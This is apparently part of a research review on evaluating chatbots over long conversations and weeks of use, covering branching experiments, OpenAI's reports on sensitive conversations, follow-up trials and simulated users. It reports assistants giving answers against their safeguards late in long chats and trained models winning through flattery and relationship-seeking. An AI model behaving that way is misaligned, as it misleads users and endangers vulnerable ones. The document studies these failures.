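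| Question | Choose and continue | Fixed histories | Random branching | Whole-conversation comparison | Usage logs | Follow-up studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer do people prefer in turn 3? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Does quality fall as a conversation gets longer? | Weak evidence | Yes, for the histories tested | Yes, if the branches are long enough | Weak evidence | Weak evidence | Weak evidence |
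| Did an early answer cause a later failure? | No | Only if researchers swap that answer | Yes | No | No | Only if they randomise that answer |
| Does the assistant behave differently after fifty turns? | No | Yes, with long histories | Yes, at great expense | Only if readers can manage fifty turns | Partly | Partly |
| Does it behave differently after several weeks? | No | Only if the model itself has changed | No | No | Partly | Yes |
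| Are users better off? | No | No | Only if researchers ask them later | No | No | Yes, if chance decides who uses which chatbot |

Over weeks, an assistant's behaviour can change because its developer updates the model, because it has stored more information about the user, or because the user now writes differently. Replaying the same saved histories every week would detect an update but neither of the other causes. Logs contain the effects of all three mixed together.

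### Why a few turns don't predict fifty

Most preference conversations have two to four turns. Suppose three assistants each have a 2% chance of making a serious mistake in each of the first ten turns. If the first assistant makes none after that, 18% of its fifty-turn conversations will contain a serious mistake. If the second stays at 2%, the share is 64%, and if the third rises to 5% after turn 10, the share is 90%. A dataset of four-turn conversations can't distinguish these assistants.

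The data also lacks the conversations that would have followed the rejected answers. If a conversation goes wrong after the runner picks an ambitious plan, comparing her with annotators who picked a gentle plan doesn't show that the ambitious plan caused the problem, because people who like ambitious plans may also be more likely to argue with medical advice.

Average scores can rise during a conversation just because dissatisfied people leave. Suppose 60 of 100 people score every answer 80, and the other 40 score every answer 40. The average is 64. If half of the dissatisfied group stop after turn 2, the average in turn 3 is 70, although the answers have not improved.

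The options may also change after turn 1, as they do in PRISM and Community Alignment, so a change in people's choices may not reflect a change in their preferences.

Required turns also make the length of a paid conversation a poor guide to how long people would naturally talk, because a real user stops when she has what she needs or gives up.

Finally, each conversation in these datasets starts without any information from earlier ones. On Monday, the runner might mention the doctor's ban, then ask about painkillers in a new chat on Thursday. An annotator who sees only Thursday's chat would have no reason to object to an answer that gives the usual dose.

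### An experiment on one early answer

Random branching can isolate the effect of a single answer. Researchers could test whether careless advice in turn 2 of the runner's conversation makes dangerous advice in turn 5 more likely:

1. Save the conversation up to the news of the doctor's ban.
2. Write two answers of similar length and tone, one advising her to rest and one offering tips for running with less pain. Pick one at random.
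3. From turn 3, send the same user messages in both versions: the request for week two, the argument for a short jog, and the question about painkillers. If the assistant asks something, reply from a fixed list of facts about her injury.
4. Let the assistant write its own later answers, using the same model and settings throughout.
5. Have readers judge the answer in turn 5 without knowing which answer came in turn 2.
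6. Compare the share of dangerous endings in the two versions.

If 30% of 200 conversations end dangerously after the careless answer, and 15% of 200 do after the good one, the estimated effect is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 23. But all 400 conversations concern the same runner. To find out whether early mistakes matter more generally, researchers should prepare 200 different openings and run both versions of each.

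Fixed user messages ensure that any systematic difference comes from how the assistant responds to the earlier answer. They also prevent the data from showing one way that answer could do harm. A real injured runner given running tips might go for a run and never ask about painkillers. Letting people write their own messages would capture such effects, but would make it harder to tell whether the assistant or the user had changed course. Researchers also couldn't give injured people dangerous advice, so they would have to use a harmless mistake, such as a plan for the wrong distance.

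*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) reports a similar experiment on conversations that had gone badly. Altering the assistant's earlier answers changed later results, even after the researchers accounted for the length of the history. Most of the conversations were sensitive to these changes, but only some of the answers in them mattered. Because the researchers selected conversations that had gone badly, the results don't show how often an early answer matters in ordinary use.

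*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested each model on 48 tasks, once with its own earlier replies in the conversation history and once with all of them removed. Across all models, 34 cases succeeded only without the replies and 5 succeeded only with them. Automatic measures of quality in the earlier turns didn't predict which conversations would fail. Human judgements might predict failure better, but researchers shouldn't assume that good ratings in turns 1 to 4 guarantee a good answer in turn 5.

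### What developers and tests show about long chats

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In the company's example, ChatGPT correctly refers a user to a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages gives an answer that goes against its safeguards. A dataset of short conversations would miss this problem, because annotators would see only the correct referral.

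Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that the company's latest models were over 95% reliable in longer conversations. OpenAI built the test from realistic scenarios that it expected to cause failures, which makes the result more impressive. However, it tested its own models against its own definition of a good answer. Clinicians who rated answers for the company agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

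OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) extends the problem to separate chats. ChatGPT can now receive short notes, which OpenAI keeps for a limited time, about earlier signs of serious risk. In tests of long single conversations, safe answers increased by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting rates, because a 50% increase could mean a rise from 40% safe answers to 60%, or from 60% to 90%.

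The ordinary quality of answers can also decline. In the test by Graf and colleagues, models won less often against GPT-4's single-turn answers as conversations grew to eight turns, though training on multi-turn data made the decline less steep. The test gave every model the same conversation histories, which makes the comparison fair but leaves out the effect of a model's own earlier mistakes. When the researchers used a weaker model to write the earlier answers, scores changed but the models usually kept the same ranking.

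### What happens when people use a chatbot for weeks

Follow-up studies can test whether first impressions last. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report a trial run with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They adjusted a Llama model to be more or less "relationship-seeking", for example by having it joke, express emotions or claim personal experiences. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to one of five versions. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the study.

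In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a scale from 0 to 100, than the versions that avoided relationship-seeking. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Anyone relying on first-session preferences would therefore have correctly identified the more engaging versions but overestimated their lead almost threefold. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the two groups, and that small gap stayed stable, so early ratings of helpfulness may predict later ones better than early ratings of engagement do.

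A comparison between two answers can't show how people's attachment or their emotional and social health change over time. As a measure of attachment, participants rated each week how sad they felt when their conversations ended. This sadness increased over the month, and it increased more with the relationship-seeking versions, even as those versions became less engaging. The relationship-seeking versions had no discernible effect on emotional or social health. Participants assigned to discuss emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to political ones, by 0.06 standard deviations.

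The trial also tested memory by giving some participants a chatbot that could use their earlier conversations. These participants clearly noticed the memory, but it made little difference to most outcomes. Memory may matter less for how people feel about a chatbot than for whether it keeps track of what a doctor has told them not to do.

Another 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions again a month later. People were not randomly assigned to this group or the group that chatted for the whole month, so the trial is better evidence about the effects of different chatbot versions than about the effects of how often people use one.

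In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or voice, on different kinds of topic, for 28 days. By the end, people who had used it for longer each day were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, even after the researchers accounted for their starting levels of each. But participants chose how long to chat, so something else in their lives may have caused both the heavy use and the loneliness.

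Average loneliness fell slightly during the study, but there was no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain the change. The researchers had asked for at least five minutes a day, and people spent an average of 5.3 minutes, so the instructions probably influenced this figure more than people's own needs did.

Longer studies tend to lose more participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that offers chatbot characters, but only 439 (37%) responded again about a year later. The study corrects for this dropout statistically, which works only if the statistical model captures why people left. It links sustained AI companionship to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower well-being. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) also follows people for a year, to test whether their reasons for using AI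 predict problematic use. Neither survey can trace an outcome to a particular chatbot answer.

### PRISM-X: the same people two years later

In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues collected new choices from 530 of PRISM's 1,500 participants in September 2025, almost two years after the original study. The share of these participants who used language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%. When they saw the description of good AI behaviour that they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. That suggests considerable stability, although it is easy to agree with one's own earlier statement, and 47% edited theirs when given the chance.

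Each participant compared four versions of a Llama model without knowing which was which. The researchers had trained one on the pooled PRISM preferences and another to adapt to each person's earlier choices. A third received a written description of the participant, and the fourth was the generic model.

Participants sent an opening message to all four models and picked the best answer. They then continued with all four side by side for at least two minutes, or about five turns, and ranked the models. They did this for PRISM's three conversation types and for a new one about emotional wellbeing. Unlike in PRISM, a model that lost the first turn could still rank highly at the end.

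The table shows how often people picked each model in the first turn. The other columns compare each model's odds of coming first with the generic model's.

| Model | First-turn choices | Odds in the first turn | Odds after the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the person's own choices | 31.8% | 1.46 | 1.7 |
| Trained on pooled choices | 28.5% | 1.31 | 1.6 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 1 | 1 |
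| Given a description of the person | 17.7% | 0.80 | 0.8 |

The models' order stayed the same, so a single turn was enough to predict their average ranking after about five turns. Training on a person's own choices added little to training on everyone's choices.

The trained models succeeded partly because their answers were longer. Each extra 100 characters in a first answer multiplied its odds of winning by 1.57. The trained models were also more flattering and relationship-seeking, and participants gave higher ratings to answers with those traits. The four-week UK trial suggests some of this appeal would have faded.

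### Whether simulated users can replace the returning participants

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on the person's profile. In one version, the simulated user read the real participant's four conversations and ranked them. In the other, it held its own conversations first. To check how consistent people are with themselves, the researchers also converted each real participant's scores into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the person had given directly.

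| Measure | Real participants | Simulated user reading real chats | Simulated user holding its own chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the participant's favourite (chance: 25%) | 68.8% | 40.1% | 32.3% |
| Agreement with the participant's full ranking (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Ranked the model in the first position best | 24.1% | 33.8% | 44.9% |
| Ranked the model in the last position best | 28.6% | 15.0% | 7.2% |

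The simulated users reproduced the models' overall popularity well, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, but there were only four models to rank. Simulated users given the real chats still ranked the top two in the wrong order. Simulated users were much worse at predicting individual people's preferences, and the order in which the models appeared affected them far more than it affected people.

The simulated users also wrote differently from people. On a scale from 1 to 10, a judge model gave people's messages an average of 7.3 for naturalness and simulated users' messages 2.3. For flattery and excessive agreement, people scored 1.2 and simulated users 3.4. Simulated users disclosed more about themselves without being asked, and often repeated details from their profiles word for word.

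For research on behaviour over time, the most important difference between real and simulated users is how flattery on one side related to flattery on the other. In conversations with real users, a more flattering answer tended to precede a more flattering user message, and vice versa. With simulated users, a more flattering user message tended to precede a less flattering answer. These are correlations, drawn only from conversations with at least three user messages, but they suggest that an experiment with simulated users could miss an escalation in flattery that occurs with real ones.

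GPT-4o is an older model, and the researchers gave it fairly simple instructions. They note that newer simulation methods are more advanced. Anyone planning to use these methods should first check that they reproduce changes from turn to turn, because matching the average ranking is a much easier test.

### Feedback from ordinary conversations

Conversations in usage logs are not paid tasks and can be long, but they usually contain only one answer per turn, so researchers have to infer what the user thought of it from the next message. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to look for signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and dissatisfaction, such as requests for revision, in 148,715 multi-turn conversations from WildChat. About 13% contained such a sign, and signs of dissatisfaction appeared in more than twice as many conversations as signs of satisfaction.

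GPT-4 then summarised what the user seemed to want. In one version of the dataset, the answer that had dissatisfied the user became the rejected one, and GPT-4 wrote a preferred answer to fit the summary. The researchers built 20,281 pairs in total. The user never saw the supposedly preferred answer, so these pairs record a guess about what the user would have chosen.

Training on the pairs improved several small models. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of answers to single requests, Phi 3's win rate rose from 24.3% to 34.9%. But it also rose to 32.5% with pairs that GPT-4 had written and judged without user feedback. For Qwen 2, the pairs without user feedback gave a slightly higher win rate, 40.6% against 39.4%. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning from GPT-4.

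Later work found several reasons to distrust such signals. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every follow-up message in 109 conversations by hand. More than half of the later user messages contained feedback, mostly negative. Satisfied users have less reason to continue, so this does not necessarily mean that the answers got worse. GPT-4o-mini detected only 36% of the feedback.

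Some users also thanked a model for helping with a harmful request, so training it to repeat the praised behaviour would make it less safe. Complaints can also mislead. *WildReward* (2026) points out that users may object when a model correctly refuses a sensitive request, and reports that filtering out such complaints improved its reward models.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the content of a complaint helps training. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite criticised answers, either with the user's complaint or from the original request alone. Using the complaint gave better results in three of four tests on MT-Bench, which has short questions, but worse results in all four tests on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests. A complaint may concern one user's unstated wish, which a model shouldn't assume other users share.

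Logs are weakest where a user says nothing. If the runner leaves after turn 4, she may be satisfied, annoyed or out jogging.

### Whether short conversations are enough

Most people may ask a chatbot only a few things at a time, in which case short conversations are the right ones to study. Two studies give this argument some support. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that in real multi-turn conversations, models often answered about as well with a reduced history as with the full one, partly because many follow-up messages contained enough information by themselves. In PRISM-X, the ranking of the models didn't change after the first turn.

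Usage data is more mixed. The WildChat conversations that Shi and colleagues used contain 628,467 utterances, or 4.2 per conversation. That is about four turns if each utterance is a user message, and the average would be lower with single-turn conversations included. Many conversations could still be longer than the average. Of the 34 WildChat conversations that Liu and colleagues labelled, 29 reached a fourth turn, and 86 of the 179 follow-up messages came in turn 5 or later. Of 74 conversations from Chatbot Arena, only 17 reached a fourth turn. These samples are small, but they suggest that datasets of short conversations represent some services much better than others.

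Rare cases also matter more than their share of use suggests. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15%, including some of the same people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. Each figure represents 150,000 people for every 100 million weekly users. A dataset could be accurate for nearly everyone else and still miss the failures that would most hurt these users.

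Short conversations can also add up. Someone who has a three-turn chat every day sends the assistant about 90 messages a month. In the UK trial's initial survey, 33% of participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Short conversations probably provide enough data for an assistant that answers quick questions, but developers of a coach or companion should also follow some users for weeks and ask them how they are doing.
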